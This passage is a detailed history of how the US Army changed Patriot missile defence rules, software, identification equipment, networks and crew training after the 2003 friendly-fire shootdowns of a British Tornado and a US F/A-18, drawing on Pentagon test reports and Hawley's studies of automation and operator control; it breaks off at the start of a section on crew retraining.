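When a Patriot crew shot down a Tornado in March 2003, the crew's authority to fire depended on the symbol on the screen. The battery had no assigned role against aircraft and should have held its fire if the symbol showed one, but the officer in the van could fire at once if it showed an anti-radiation missile. According to the British inquiry, the crew had about a minute to decide. Their evidence was a descent that fitted very broad criteria for such a missile and the lack of a Mode 4 reply. They could still reach the battalion by radio through a neighbouring battery, but the rules allowed them to fire in self-defence without doing so.

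The Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2017 doctrine allows a unit to operate autonomously only if it has lost voice, data link and text chat with its headquarters. The battery that shot down the Tornado in 2003 had a voice relay, so it would not have qualified. If a track was labelled as an aircraft, a crew in that position would normally have to use the relay to request permission to fire, then wait for an answer.

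If every communication link fails, the commander of the firing unit takes full responsibility and follows the last rules and weapons control status received. Under "tight" or "hold", the crew must not fire on an unidentified aircraft unless it shows itself to be hostile or attacks. Under "free", they may shoot it down. A status that was reasonable when the links failed could be dangerous an hour later, when friendly aircraft are returning, and nobody can tell the crew that the status has changed.

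The crew can still query the aircraft's transponder and compare its path with the published routes. Under the 2017 edition, planners should include procedures for recovering aircraft that cannot identify themselves. The RAF's board found the 2003 instructions for aircrew flying without IFF misleading. But clear procedures help only a pilot who knows that the transponder has failed, and the Tornado's crew had no warning of the failure.

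If the symbol is for an anti-radiation missile, the published doctrine changes almost nothing. The crew may still fire in self-defence, as quickly and on the same evidence as before. Under the rule Hawley describes, they could not fire at all, because they would have no way of reaching the Air Force. That rule would have saved the Tornado, but against a real anti-radiation missile the crew could only shut down the radar and take cover.

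The published rules are thus strictest for tracks labelled as aircraft, although both fatal engagements in 2003 began with a missile label.

### The price of asking

Asking a higher headquarters for permission to fire gives a friendly aircraft another chance to be identified. The sector controller may know that a strike force is coming home late or that a pilot has reported a broken transponder. Even if he has no such information, the delay may help, as it probably would have with the Tornado.

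Delay is most dangerous against cruise missiles. A cruise missile flying at 800 kilometres an hour covers about 13 kilometres a minute, and if it flies low, the radar may not detect it until it is close. It also flies like an aircraft, so a cautious crew has good reason to ask about it before firing. The Joint Chiefs of Staff write that when many aircraft and cruise missiles attack at once, a commander may have to accept less certain identification, and more risk of friendly fire, so that fewer attackers get through.

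Asking the controller about a small drone may not give the crew better information. According to the 2017 edition, many friendly drones carry no IFF and look similar or identical to the enemy's, so the controller may know no more than the crew. This is a good argument for letting the lowest-level units decide, as the Joint Chiefs' example does for short-range weapons. But Patriot missiles have a longer range and reach airspace that friendly pilots use. The example does not specify whether a Patriot crew facing a drone should follow the rule for aircraft or the looser one.

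Centralised control also creates a queue. The Defense Science Board expected future wars to involve simultaneous missile and aircraft attacks, which would produce the most requests when there was least time to judge each one. If a controller needed 20 seconds to judge each track, a raid of 30 would take him ten minutes. By then, a cruise missile at the back of the queue would have flown more than 130 kilometres. The 2017 edition advises a control post to keep engagement authority if it can adequately manage the battle, which implies handing it down when it cannot. Battery crews who had been asking permission for every aircraft would then receive that authority in the middle of a heavy attack.

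## The first changes to operating modes and software, 2004 to 2007

The Air Force took engagement authority away from Patriot crews in April 2003, but the equipment in the van stayed the same. A battery in automatic mode with a ready launcher would still fire at a track that qualified as a missile. Preventing that required new controls and software, and two reviews in 2004 set out what these should achieve.

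The Defense Science Board worked on its study from August 2003 to June 2004. In October 2003 the Army briefed the Board on a Patriot development plan that included a response to the war's lessons. In its summary the Board called for "more operator involvement and control", which it expected to require changes to software, displays and training. Hawley quotes a more pointed extract from the full report, which recommends that Patriot move away from full automation and towards a "man-in-the-loop" philosophy, in which the system cannot complete an engagement without a person. The Board also wanted the Army to keep upgrading its Patriot batteries while it developed MEADS, which was due to replace Patriot gradually by about 2015.

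A spokesman for Raytheon, which builds Patriot, told SpaceNews that the Board had confirmed that the system performed as designed. That was probably true, but the Board had criticized the design itself. Baker Spring of the Heritage Foundation, a think tank, hoped the Pentagon would modify Patriot without slowing down future operations. Philip Coyle, the former Pentagon testing chief, thought operators could have more say in each shot without adding much time.

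The Army Research Laboratory carried out the second review. It became known as the Patriot Vigilance project because General Vane had complained of a "lack of vigilance" among operators and an "absolute trust in automation". Hawley and his colleagues spent the summer and autumn of 2004 reading the inquiry documents, interviewing people around Fort Bliss and watching crews train. They concluded that Patriot's designers had automated functions without working out what work that would leave for the operators, or whether people could do it.

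They briefed Vane in October 2004 and made two recommendations. The first was that the Army re-examine the automation, the operators' roles and the chain of command so that soldiers, not the system, made the final decision to fire. They called this effective human supervisory control. Supervisory control means monitoring an automated process and stepping in when it errs, and Hawley adds that a crew that accepts the computer's recommendations uncritically is not doing this effectively. The second recommendation concerned the crews' expertise.

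Hawley and Mares (2007) write in *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams* that a crew deciding whether to shoot needs equipment that can give it an adequate picture of the situation and the expertise to understand that picture. This is a harder standard to meet than putting a person in the loop. A consent button makes the system wait, but the person pressing it may have no information beyond what the computer has. Some of the changes after 2003 made the system wait for a person, while others were meant to give that person better information.

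### Weapon Safe

Weapon Safe, the consent control that replaced standby, was the most direct answer to the demand for human control. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from a paragraph in Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). Hawley writes that after the shootdowns, some Patriot units kept their launchers in standby as standard practice so that the system could not engage automatically. The practice therefore seems to have continued after the loss of the F/A-18 on 2 April.

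Hawley calls standby a poor solution and says that Weapon Safe had the same operational effect "without the downside". He does not explain the downside, but it is fairly clear from the F/A-18 shootdown. The table compares the two arrangements for a battery in automatic mode. Hawley does not describe the console steps for Weapon Safe, so its entries are inferred from his statement that operators must consent to "a track engagement".

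| Event | Launchers in standby | Weapon Safe |
|---|---|---|
| The software selects a track as a target | No launcher is available, so the battery does not fire | A launcher may be ready, but the system waits for consent |
| The crew does nothing | The battery does not fire | The battery does not fire |
| An officer wants to prepare for a shot | He orders a launcher to ready, and the system fires | He can have a launcher ready without firing |
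| An officer decides to shoot | He orders a launcher to ready, and the system fires | An operator consents to the track, and the system fires |
| Another track then qualifies as a target | The ready launcher can fire at it automatically | An operator must consent again |

When launchers were in standby, crews needed the same order to prepare them and to fire. Weapon Safe separates the two steps and ties the decision to fire to a particular track. A launcher that is already prepared should also fire sooner than one in standby, which matters against short-range rockets.

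The Army probably chose Weapon Safe over semi-automatic mode because, as Hawley writes, semi-automatic mode gives crews too little help against ballistic missiles. Weapon Safe required consent just before launch and presumably left the rest of the automatic sequence unchanged. On Sheridan's scale, it moved Patriot from step six, where the computer acts unless a person vetoes it within a limited time, back to step five, where the computer needs a person's approval to act.

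On 2 April 2003, Weapon Safe would have stopped the battery from firing when the tactical director ordered the launchers to ready. It might not have saved Lieutenant White, because the operators believed the missile was real and one of them could have consented to firing a few seconds later. The benefit is even less certain for the Tornado. If the crew deliberately launched the missile, as the British Ministry of Defence's account implies, someone had already consented to the engagement, and Weapon Safe would have helped only if having to give consent had made the crew hesitate or look again.

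The control also has a drawback in a large salvo, because the crew has to consent to every target and any missile it does not reach in time gets through. The Army could limit this risk by letting commanders switch the control off in a heavy attack, but Hawley does not say whether they can or who would decide.

He gives no date for Weapon Safe either. He places it within a five-year effort that followed the project's October 2004 report, so it probably reached units between 2005 and 2010. His long review of September 2007 does not mention it, which suggests it arrived in the later part of that period.

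### A satellite radio for the battalion

The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* described two other changes in December 2004, including a satellite radio at the battalion's information and coordination central. The radio gave the battalion voice and data links to the higher headquarters that held identification and engagement authority.

The radio addressed one of the Board's main criticisms, that air defence units did not share a common picture of the sky. On 2 April 2003, a radio link like this could have let the tactical director check the two batteries' matching reports with someone who had other sources. The link also made the Air Force's restrictions more workable, because a battalion that must request permission to fire needs reliable communications.

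The radio would have helped less in the Tornado case, because the communication problem was between the battery and its battalion, and the self-defence rules did not require the crew to ask anyone about the track.

The Army listed the radio among changes it was making or had made, but gave no installation date or number of battalions. It said lessons from Iraq had "already improved" Patriot's performance, so at least some of the changes must have reached units by the end of 2004.

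### Better labels for tracks

The other change was a set of software improvements for better "identification, classification and correlation of airborne objects". Patriot had misclassified the Tornado, but the Army did not say whether it had adopted the tighter criteria that the RAF's board of inquiry wanted for classifying a target as an anti-radiation missile.

Tighter criteria make a battery less likely to fire at a friendly aircraft but more likely to ignore a real missile flying towards its radar. Measuring the second risk would require a flight test with a realistic target, which the Army had trouble arranging. According to the fiscal 2006 entry on Patriot by the Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation, *PATRIOT / Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program (PATRIOT/MEADS CAP)*, the Army had obtained a suitable target through the Navy but lost it to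 a higher-priority project. The 2007 entry of the same title reported that the test was due in December 2007. For more than four years after the Tornado's loss, therefore, the Army could not show in flight how well Patriot would defend itself against the kind of missile it had mistaken the aircraft for.

Correlation means deciding whether detections by different sensors come from the same object. If the software gets this wrong, one aircraft can appear as two tracks, only one of them labeled friendly, or a friendly aircraft can be given the label of something else nearby. Good correlation could have helped on 2 April by matching the supposed missile to a known F/A-18, but only if another sensor had tracked the aircraft and a network had delivered the data. The Board had found both the communication links and the ability to correlate tracks inadequate, so new software in the van could fix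 only part of the problem.

It also could not fix a transponder that had lost power. Replacing Mode 4 with Mode 5, a newer form of IFF, took much longer.

### PDB-6 and the Fire Coordination Center

The largest package of changes came in Post-Deployment Build 6 (PDB-6), a release of Patriot software. Hawley writes that the Army developed it to address many of the deficiencies seen in Iraq and generally blamed for the shootdowns. Raytheon described it as a mixture of user requests, planned performance improvements and lessons from Iraq, so only part of it was about friendly fire. It is unclear which of the fixes announced in December 2004 reached units in earlier software and which first arrived with PDB-6.

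The Army also used the operational test of PDB-6 to try a new way of making decisions, adding a Fire Coordination Center to the battalion's command post. Hawley compares it to the combat information centre of a Navy Aegis cruiser, where a team assembles data from many sources for the officers who decide whether to fire. If the idea worked, the new centre would become Patriot's "trigger-puller", replacing the van and the battalion's existing control post in that role. Hawley saw the change as an admission by the Army's air defence branch that two people in a van could no longer run an air battle.

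Both shootdowns suggested a need for such a team. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had little information beyond a symbol on a screen and an unanswered IFF query. A larger team could have one person follow the flight schedule, another talk to the Air Force, and a third look for signs that the radar was wrong.

According to Hawley, the Army still had to show that the center would give decision-makers the extra information they needed for more accurate decisions, and that it would do so in time. These aims conflict because talking to each person who adds information takes time. There is time for this when an aircraft is several minutes away, but a short-range missile could easily arrive before the center reached a decision.

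In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes, which had an Aegis combat information centre, shot down an Iranian airliner. Hawley and Mares write that the US Navy then spent more than ten years studying how teams in such centres make decisions. It concluded that how well operators understand a situation depends on their expertise, however sophisticated their equipment.

### Testing PDB-6

The first flights with PDB-6 tested whether Patriot could hit its targets. In November 2005, according to the test director's 2005 entry, a battery using the software detected, tracked and engaged a ballistic missile target and shared its data over a network, but the interceptor missed. The 2006 entry attributes the miss to a fault in the interceptor shortly after launch. Results improved in 2006, when the Army engaged three ballistic missiles, a cruise missile and a small target aircraft in four flight tests.

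In one test, Raytheon's engineers programmed a deliberate miss to make the crew and the control system engage the target again. Satellite Today's *Patriot Downs Two Target Missiles In Successful Test* (2006) describes another test, in which three fire units worked together as a battalion and destroyed two ballistic missile targets in quick succession. Both were useful tests of Patriot's main job, but they offered little opportunity to show that a battery could hold its fire on friendly aircraft, because the range had only one or two targets and no friendly traffic.

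A unit of ordinary soldiers operated the system in the operational test, called a limited user test, which made it closer to war. The test began in August 2006 with simulated battles at Fort Bliss. In September, the Army used a joint centre in Colorado to test how well Patriot exchanged data with other air defence systems. In live firings in October and November, Patriot hit all three targets: two ballistic missiles and a cruise missile that was hard to detect by radar. The unit also ran the system in the field for a sustained period in November, and the Army ran more simulator tests in January and February 2007.

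The Pentagon's test director reported that Patriot met its requirements for effectiveness and for defended area against some ballistic missiles but not others, and that its performance against aircraft and cruise missiles was "mixed". The equipment was reliable in the field, a clear improvement on the earlier development tests. In those tests, a battery had a critical failure every 7.8 hours, when the requirement was no more than one every 21 hours. However, the unit took too long to repair the equipment, set it up and pack it away.

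The most encouraging result for preventing friendly fire came from a demonstration in Colorado. Patriot worked with other air defence systems markedly better there than it had in the last such demonstration, in 2002, although some problems remained.

Hawley, whose team evaluated the human side of the test, reports a much worse result. He writes that fratricides "similar to those that occurred" in Iraq were still far too frequent, as were the conditions that lead to them, including dropped tracks, wrongly correlated tracks and lost network connections. He does not say how many friendly aircraft the unit engaged or how many chances it had to do so. The test director's public entry does not mention fratricide. It describes performance against aircraft as "mixed", which could cover such errors or only enemy aircraft that got through.

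Hawley was arguing for better training, so he had reasons to emphasise the failures. But he was present at the test and was criticising an Army programme in an Army report, so his account of the bad results is probably right. It is too vague to show whether PDB-6 reduced the rate of error.

### Bad software or an unprepared crew

The test unit had prepared from the autumn of 2005 to the summer of 2006. Its soldiers took courses on the new equipment and then practised together. They completed the scheduled events, but according to Hawley and Mares, individuals and crews did not reach the required levels of performance. The training put too little emphasis on fighting an air battle, its standards were inadequate, and soldiers got poor feedback on their mistakes.

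The bad results therefore have at least two possible explanations. PDB-6 may have failed to correct the faults of 2003, or the software may have been sound but the crews unable to use it. Hawley warns that a test with an unprepared crew cannot show which explanation is right. He borrows the term "hollow test" from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, for a test that meets the requirement to hold one but from which people learn little about the system.

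To separate the effects of software and training, the Army could have run the same simulated battles with four groups: well-prepared and poorly prepared crews, with either the old software or PDB-6. If the well-prepared crews made few errors with PDB-6 but many with the old software, the improvement would be due to the new release. If preparation accounted for most of the difference in errors with either version, it would be due to training. The published accounts describe only one of these groups, a poorly prepared unit using PDB-6.

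Still, the recurrence of the problems Hawley lists is fairly good evidence that PDB-6 and the networks around it had not removed the causes of the 2003 incidents. Dropped tracks and lost connections are mostly technical failures. Crews can contribute to them by setting up the equipment badly, but even an expert crew cannot make a radar keep every track. Crew skill matters more at the next stage, when an operator either notices the error or fires, so the test is weaker evidence of whether good operators would have caught the errors.

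The test equipment also could not properly reproduce either shootdown. The Army had only one simulator of the required type, so it could test only one battery at a time, but the shootdown of 2 April 2003 had involved two batteries and their battalion. According to the test director's recommendations for 2006, the simulator also needed an upgrade to model IFF, so it could not properly represent the missing reply that contributed to the Tornado shootdown. The Army had not acted on a 2005 recommendation to test Patriot during large exercises with many different types of aircraft.

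These limits were especially serious for the Fire Coordination Center, which was meant to help a battalion make sense of reports from several batteries and from outside the battalion. A simulator connected to one battery could not test that thoroughly. The Army acquired a second simulator for the next test, of PDB-6.5, which it planned for 2009.

Hawley says that test planners often rewrite events during a test to work around what a crew cannot do, and that he saw a great deal of this in the PDB-6 test. The rewriting makes the results harder to interpret. It probably made them look better, and if so, the errors he reports occurred under easier conditions than originally planned.

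The test unit had gone through the Army's own training for the new equipment, and other battalions could expect much the same. Its results may therefore be a good guide to what would happen when the Army issued PDB-6, even though an unprepared crew could not show the software at its best. For a commander deciding whether to send PDB-6 to the field, the relevant finding was that a unit with this training still shot at friendly aircraft.

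The Army Evaluation Center similarly found that PDB-6 demanded more of operators than the Army's training standard prepared them for. The Pentagon's test director agreed, but only for "some Patriot operations", and added that PDB-6 had increased the workload of some operators. The changes were meant to strengthen human control, but giving the crew more decisions and more information also gave them more work, and a busy operator has less time to question a track.

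Hawley's 2011 article quotes J. Michael Gilmore, then the Pentagon's test director, as saying that the most recent Patriot test had again required more expertise than the Army's standard provided. The repeated result suggests that the standard itself was too low, rather than that one unit happened to be badly prepared.

### Release despite the results

The Army then sought a conditional materiel release, which allows it to issue equipment with known deficiencies on the understanding that it will fix them later. Hawley writes that his team came under "enormous pressure" to support the release. The request contained what he calls the usual assurance that all was well with the system and mostly left out the human errors and training problems.

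The Army had reason to release PDB-6, because Patriot's existing software had contributed to two fatal shootdowns and even an imperfect replacement could be safer. PDB-6 also improved the exchange of data with other systems. But the Army could not show that it was safer when ordinary crews used it, because it had not compared the two versions under the same conditions. If operators took the new release as proof that the engineers had fixed the problem, it could also have restored some of the unquestioning trust that the reviews had criticised.

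The Army's rules made it easier to delay the software for a technical deficiency than for a training deficiency. When a test revealed a technical deficiency, the programme manager had to submit a "get well" plan, and an independent evaluator monitored the repairs. Other commands were responsible for training deficiencies, and the PDB-6 evaluator judged that he had no authority to demand a plan from them. He could tell them about the problem, but they did not have to reply.

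Testers also gave crew performance a lower status, classing it as a matter of supporting the system rather than as part of how well the system worked. Hawley found that they wanted to measure it mostly with questionnaires. An operator who does not understand a new function may not know what he has missed, so his answers can make his performance look better than it was.

In September 2007, Hawley still described the release as a request, and he does not say when PDB-6 reached ordinary battalions.

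### What became of the Fire Coordination Center

The Fire Coordination Center does not seem to have replaced the people in the van. In 2007 Hawley listed it among the beneficial changes still to come. In 2011 he wrote that his team had helped to improve and test the chain of posts involved in an engagement, and in 2017 he wrote that the Army had modified this chain to provide more oversight. Neither account mentions the center by name.

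Later descriptions of Patriot units are consistent with this. *Dismounted Patriot Information Coordination Central* (Li, 2018) describes a battalion on Okinawa whose information and coordination central still sent identification and engagement orders to four batteries. The Army had given the battalion a version of this post that soldiers could move out of its vehicle. Drzymala and colleagues (2019) still described an officer and an assistant running the radar and firing the missiles from the battery's van.

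It is unclear why these accounts stop mentioning the center. The PDB-6 test could not properly show its value, and the need to act quickly against ballistic missiles was always an argument against it. In 2007 Hawley mentioned the center alongside a new command system that the Army was planning for all its air and missile defence units, and the Army may have preferred to wait for that system. Some of the center's functions may have survived under another name, but the arrangement it was meant to replace remained in use.

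## Later software, identification equipment and networks, 2008 to 2026

The Army followed PDB-6 with PDB-6.5, PDB-7 and PDB-8, and had soldiers test each release. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) publishes a short unclassified account of such tests every year. These accounts cover classification, IFF, crew preparation and the links between batteries, all of which failed in 2003. They do not name the Patriot units that took part or give the number of friendly aircraft, if any, that crews shot at.

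### PDB-6.5

In November and December 2008, more than five years after the shootdowns, the Army ran a development test of PDB-6.5 at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico and Redstone Arsenal in Alabama. According to the fiscal 2009 entry of *Patriot / Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program (PATRIOT/MEADS CAP)*, Patriot met most of its objectives, but in some ground runs it still misclassified targets, engaged targets it should have left alone, or failed to engage targets it should have shot at. DOT&E did not specify whether the targets Patriot should have left alone were friendly aircraft or missiles on course to land harmlessly.

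In May 2009, shortly before soldiers had to use the software in an operational test, the Army checked the crews' written procedures at Fort Bliss. Of the procedures for 102 critical tasks, it confirmed 19 as they stood, made minor changes to another 19, rewrote 46 and could not test 18.

That test ran at White Sands from November 2009 to July 2010. It was the first to link two simulators, which let the battalion's staff see a combined picture from two batteries, as the battalion had on 2 April 2003. The Army had wanted the second simulator partly to load the system with realistic numbers of targets, "including friendly aircraft", as DOT&E put it after the PDB-6 test.

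DOT&E reported that PDB-6.5 did better than before against some threats and worse against others. It could not give an overall result for aircraft, cruise missiles or drones because the Army had not run the simulations needed to estimate how often an interceptor would destroy them. Data for anti-radiation missiles did not yet exist. During a live firing in December 2009, Patriot dropped its track of a cruise missile target partway through the planned engagements. Dropped tracks were among the conditions that Hawley had linked to friendly fire in the PDB-6 test.

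DOT&E also found that Patriot had become too complex for its operators' abilities and training. This test was almost certainly the basis for Gilmore's remark, quoted by Hawley in Armed Forces Journal, that Patriot needed "a higher level of operator expertise that exceeds the current Army training standard".

The Army then corrected the software and tested it again, but without representative soldiers at the consoles. By the time DOT&E noted this in its fiscal 2011 entry, ordinary units were using the corrected version, which no comparable crew had tried in an operational test.

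### PDB-7 and PDB-8

During the development test of PDB-7, from July 2011 to March 2012, Patriot sometimes failed to transmit messages properly and once selected a launcher with no missiles available. DOT&E also reported "degraded track triangulation between batteries", meaning that batteries were worse at combining their measurements to locate an object. This was a setback because isolated batteries had already been a problem for Patriot.

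The soldiers' test of PDB-7 began at White Sands in May 2012 and ended in January 2013. The Army had moved many of the test unit's experienced operators to units that were about to deploy, so the crews varied widely in skill. This made it harder to tell software faults from beginners' mistakes. In a live firing in August 2012, the crews were not supposed to know when the targets would be launched, but they overheard the range's communications. The firing was therefore a poor test of judgment, because a crew that knows a missile is coming has little reason to question what is on its screen.

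DOT&E again found that Patriot's performance had improved against some threats and worsened against others, and put the details in a classified report. It judged the training inadequate for complex engagements, as it had in the two previous tests.

In its fiscal 2012 entry, DOT&E still recommended that the Army upgrade the simulators to model IFF, as it had after the PDB-6 test. A year later the recommendation was no longer listed as open, so the Army had presumably done the work by then.

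The training problem lasted longer. DOT&E's fiscal 2014 entry, *Patriot Advanced Capability-3 (PAC-3)*, reported that no money was available to fix it and that managers had decided to accept "the risk to the operational test assessment". The phrase refers to the risk of a bad test result, but inadequate training also puts pilots at risk.

PDB-8 was meant to improve combat identification and Patriot's use of Mode 5, and to reduce false tracks, aims that closely matched the failures of 2003. In the development test, from July 2015 to July 2016, Patriot again did not always classify targets correctly. DOT&E reported that its IFF equipment sent too many queries and worked less well than it had under PDB-7. The excess queries risked jamming aircraft transponders, as they had in exercises before the war. The Army changed the software and planned to check the fix in the operational test. The training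 software also sometimes produced false alerts and displayed scripted targets incorrectly.

The operational test lasted from September 2016 to November 2017 and included simulated battles, work with other air defence systems, sustained field operations and live firings. Patriot hit all five of its live targets. DOT&E found the training inadequate for the fourth release in a row and kept the shortfalls in effectiveness classified. It was more favourable in its final public summary, in the fiscal 2018 entry, where it found PDB-8 at least as effective as PDB-7. But it also reported new problems with how well the equipment suited its operators, and its only recommendation that year was to fix them. DOT&E did not say in either summary whether the IFF repair worked.

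The Army repeatedly delayed two tests directly relevant to the shootdowns. It postponed the flight test against an anti-radiation missile again, until 2021, because it still had no suitable target. By 2017 it had still not tested Patriot in large joint exercises, so there was little evidence of how often the system targeted the wrong object in crowded airspace.

The next release, PDB-8.1, was due for a soldiers' test in June 2021. The pandemic disrupted the schedule, and according to DOT&E the Army moved the test to March 2022.

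### Why a friendly aircraft may not answer

A transponder can answer a Mode 4 query correctly only if it holds the same secret key as the battery's interrogator. A correct reply is strong evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but a friendly aircraft may give no reply for many reasons. The transponder may be switched off or, like the Tornado's, have no power. The aircraft or the battery may hold the wrong key. The aircraft's body can block the path between its antenna and the radar during a turn. If many radars query one aircraft at once, the transponder may be unable to answer them all, or the replies may overlap and become unreadable.

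Mode 5 uses stronger encryption and a signal that is less affected by jamming and overlapping replies. A reply can identify the individual aircraft and, in a more advanced version, give its position. Mode 5 also has a last-chance query that a transponder answers even if the pilot has set it to standby. These features remove some causes of missing replies, but a transponder without power still cannot reply.

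The change to Mode 5 took more than a decade. Patriot had Mode 5 equipment by late 2008, but the Army could not use it in the development test of PDB-6.5. The Federal Aviation Administration, which runs US civil air traffic control, was concerned that the interrogators could also transmit Mode S signals, which civil aircraft use. The Army disabled that function. An upgraded engagement control station with better IFF followed in 2019, according to *Patriot*, a profile by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The American services aimed for a first joint Mode 5 capability for aircraft in 2014 and full fielding in 2020. Patriot crews in the 2010s therefore had to expect some friendly aircraft to lack the new equipment.

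An aircraft that does not answer IFF may still be friendly, even if transponders are very reliable. With 4,000 friendly sorties for every enemy missile, as in 2003, IFF that failed on one sortie in 100 would leave 40 silent friendly aircraft for each missile. If it failed on one in 10,000, there would still be 0.4 for each missile, and about 29% of silent tracks would be friendly (0.4 out of 1.4). Civil airliners, which do not answer military codes, would add to the silent tracks.

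A crew also knows a track's speed, height and direction, which rule out a missile in most of these cases. They did not rule one out for the Tornado, so crews needed a check from a source other than the battery's radar and IFF.

### From one radar to a shared picture

The Army's Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS) is a network that connects radars, launchers and command posts. It combines data from radars that previously could not work together into a single track, then passes that track to the launcher best placed to shoot (Breaking Defense, 2020). Patriot radars and launchers connect to the network through interface kits and radio relays, as do the Army's Sentinel radars, which watch for aircraft. Battalions and batteries use the same kind of command post, called an engagement operations center, in place of Patriot's separate control posts. According to CSIS, IBCS allows one battery's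 radar to guide another battery's missiles.

A network like this could have helped in both shootdowns. Another radar might have tracked the Tornado from further away and recorded it flying like an aircraft before it began its descent. If the Tornado had answered an IFF query earlier in its flight, the friendly label could have stayed with the track after the transponder failed. For the F/A-18, the network could have supplied a report from a different type of radar.

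To combine tracks, the software converts each radar's measurements to a common map and time and predicts where every known object should be. If a new measurement falls close enough to a prediction, the software assigns it to that object. Otherwise it starts a new track. Small errors make matching difficult. If a radar's recorded orientation is wrong by one degree, an aircraft 100 kilometres away appears about 1.7 kilometres out of place. If the time stamp on a report is wrong by two seconds, a jet flying at 250 metres a second appears 500 metres out of place.

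Engineers must decide how close two detections have to be to count as one aircraft. If the limit is too tight, the system splits one aircraft into two tracks, and if it is too loose, the system merges neighbouring aircraft and can mix up their labels. Close neighbours are an ordinary problem, since the Tornado and the F/A-18 were each flying with another aircraft.

A shared picture also spreads mistakes. Operators might see a labelled track without realising that it came from a single radar. They would need to know which sensors had contributed to the track and whether those sensors could all have made the same mistake, as the two Patriot radars may have done on 2 April 2003.

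### Testing the Integrated Battle Command System

The connection was meant to end the battery's isolation, and the basic idea worked in November 2015, when a PAC-3 missile destroyed a low-flying cruise missile target using data from a distant Sentinel radar. The first test with soldiers, at White Sands and Fort Bliss from March to May 2016, went badly. DOT&E reported that for most of the sustained operations phase, the workstations displayed several false tracks when only one test aircraft was in the air. Operators often struggled to pick out the targets that mattered. Duplicate tracks were a serious problem on Link 16, the data network that American aircraft, ships and ground units use to share what they see.

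Soldiers also could not coordinate effectively with those who held identification and engagement authority. Workstations slowed or froze, and the median repair took about 13 minutes, far longer than either crew had to decide in 2003. DOT&E estimated a 6% chance that the system would run for 72 hours without a failure that stopped it, while the requirement was 90%. The Army postponed its production decision until the contractor, Northrop Grumman, had corrected the software.

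Later tests went better. In an August 2019 flight test, the network intercepted a small target aircraft farther away than a Patriot unit could have alone, according to DOT&E. The second test with soldiers ran from July to September 2020 and included jamming. Pandemic travel restrictions kept DOT&E staff from attending, but from the early data DOT&E judged the software more stable and the hardware more reliable than in 2016. In some events, however, the command posts did not all show the same air picture. This could be dangerous if a battery asked its battalion about an aircraft and the battalion saw a different track or label.

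Patriot units were also learning to fire using data from THAAD, an Army system that intercepts ballistic missiles at higher altitudes. In a test in February 2020, two Patriot missiles fired using THAAD data missed their target. An error in a new process for updating the missiles' software caused the miss. Laboratory checks did not find the error because they had used a different process. A repeat of the test in October succeeded.

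The final operational test of IBCS shows why manufacturers' reports need to be read alongside the test office's. In March 2022 Northrop Grumman told Defense News that the system had intercepted three targets in two flights, in some cases under electronic attack (*IBCS challenged in two flight tests during operational evaluation*, 2022). DOT&E's *Army Integrated Air and Missile Defense (AIAMD)* (fiscal 2022) says that the Army had split the test into two phases because of known software deficiencies, and that testers found more of them during the first phase, which included these flights. Both accounts can be true, because a system can hit its targets and still have faults that affect how crews see and manage a wider battle.

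The second phase ended in October 2022, after changes to the software. DOT&E's full assessment, issued in March 2023, is classified. In April 2023 the Pentagon approved full production, and the Army received conditional permission to issue the equipment to one test battalion in the continental United States, according to DOT&E's fiscal 2023 entry. The conditional release indicates that some work remained. In its fiscal 2024 entry, DOT&E left its assessment unchanged and again asked the Army to complete the corrections. It planned a follow-on test for April to June 2025, but the Army was considering sending some of the equipment overseas that year, which could delay the test.

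### A radar that looks in every direction

Patriot's existing radars search only part of the sky at a time. The Lower Tier Air and Missile Defense Sensor (LTAMDS), which RTX's Raytheon division is building to replace them, covers all 360 degrees. This would probably help crews avoid friendly fire by giving them a longer history of each aircraft. They would see a jet returning to base from behind the battery earlier, and could judge it by more than its last few manoeuvres. They would also have more tracks to watch.

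The Army connected one of the new radars to IBCS for an operational test in November 2023. Soldiers of the 3-43 Air Defense Artillery battalion, which had served as the network's test unit, operated the radar with a single command post and four simulated launchers. They spent three days fighting simulated battles and four days tracking live aircraft without jamming or other opposition. DOT&E's *Integrated Fires Test Campaign (IFTC)* reports that the test was inadequate for judging the radar's effectiveness, because most of the test depended on simulation tools that the Army had not finished or accredited. Nobody from outside the Army's air defence community took part, so the soldiers did not have to agree on an aircraft's identity with an Air Force controller.

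Defense Daily's *Army Conducts Another Successful Patriot-LTAMDS-IBCS Air And Missile Defense Test* reports that the same battalion carried out two live intercept tests at White Sands on 6 December 2024. RTX (2024) announced that soldiers had used the radar to guide PAC-3 missiles to cruise and ballistic missile targets, and a company executive said the programme was "demonstrating its readiness for initial fielding". In August 2025 the company said a further flight test had demonstrated coverage in every direction (The Aviationist, 2025). These are the maker's claims, and they concern finding and hitting targets, not how well the radar tells friendly aircraft from enemy ones.

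The Army was buying the radar while this testing continued. Raytheon won a contract worth more than $2 billion in August 2024 to supply the United States and Poland, and Defence Connect's *Raytheon completes successful test of LTAMDS and Patriot PAC-2 missile* reports that the company expected to move officially into production in early 2025. The Army was also considering sending prototypes overseas before finishing operational testing. Patriot units were in heavy demand, and The War Zone's *New Patriot Missile Interceptor Axed By Army* reports that the Army wanted to rely on them less by assembling forces from any radars and launchers IBCS could connect.

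The 2024 test campaign kept the new radar and another new weapon on separate networks. DOT&E expected the 2026 campaign to be the first chance to try several of the new radars and launchers, including Patriot launchers, on one network. This would test correlation much harder than the 2023 test, which used one radar and one command post. DOT&E advised the Army to include the Navy and the Missile Defense Agency because the campaign was to prepare for the defence of Guam, where the services' systems would have to share a single air picture.

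## Retraining crews to question the machine, 2004 to 2011

A consent control such as Weapon Safe does little good if the operator approves whatever the computer recommends. In September 2003 the U.S. Army acknowledged in an information paper that training problems "may have been a contributing factor" in the friendly fire in Iraq. The Army's board of inquiry was much harsher. Its report is classified, but *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) quotes the board's verdict that Patriot was "too lethal" for crews trained to "such a limited standard".

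### What the board criticised

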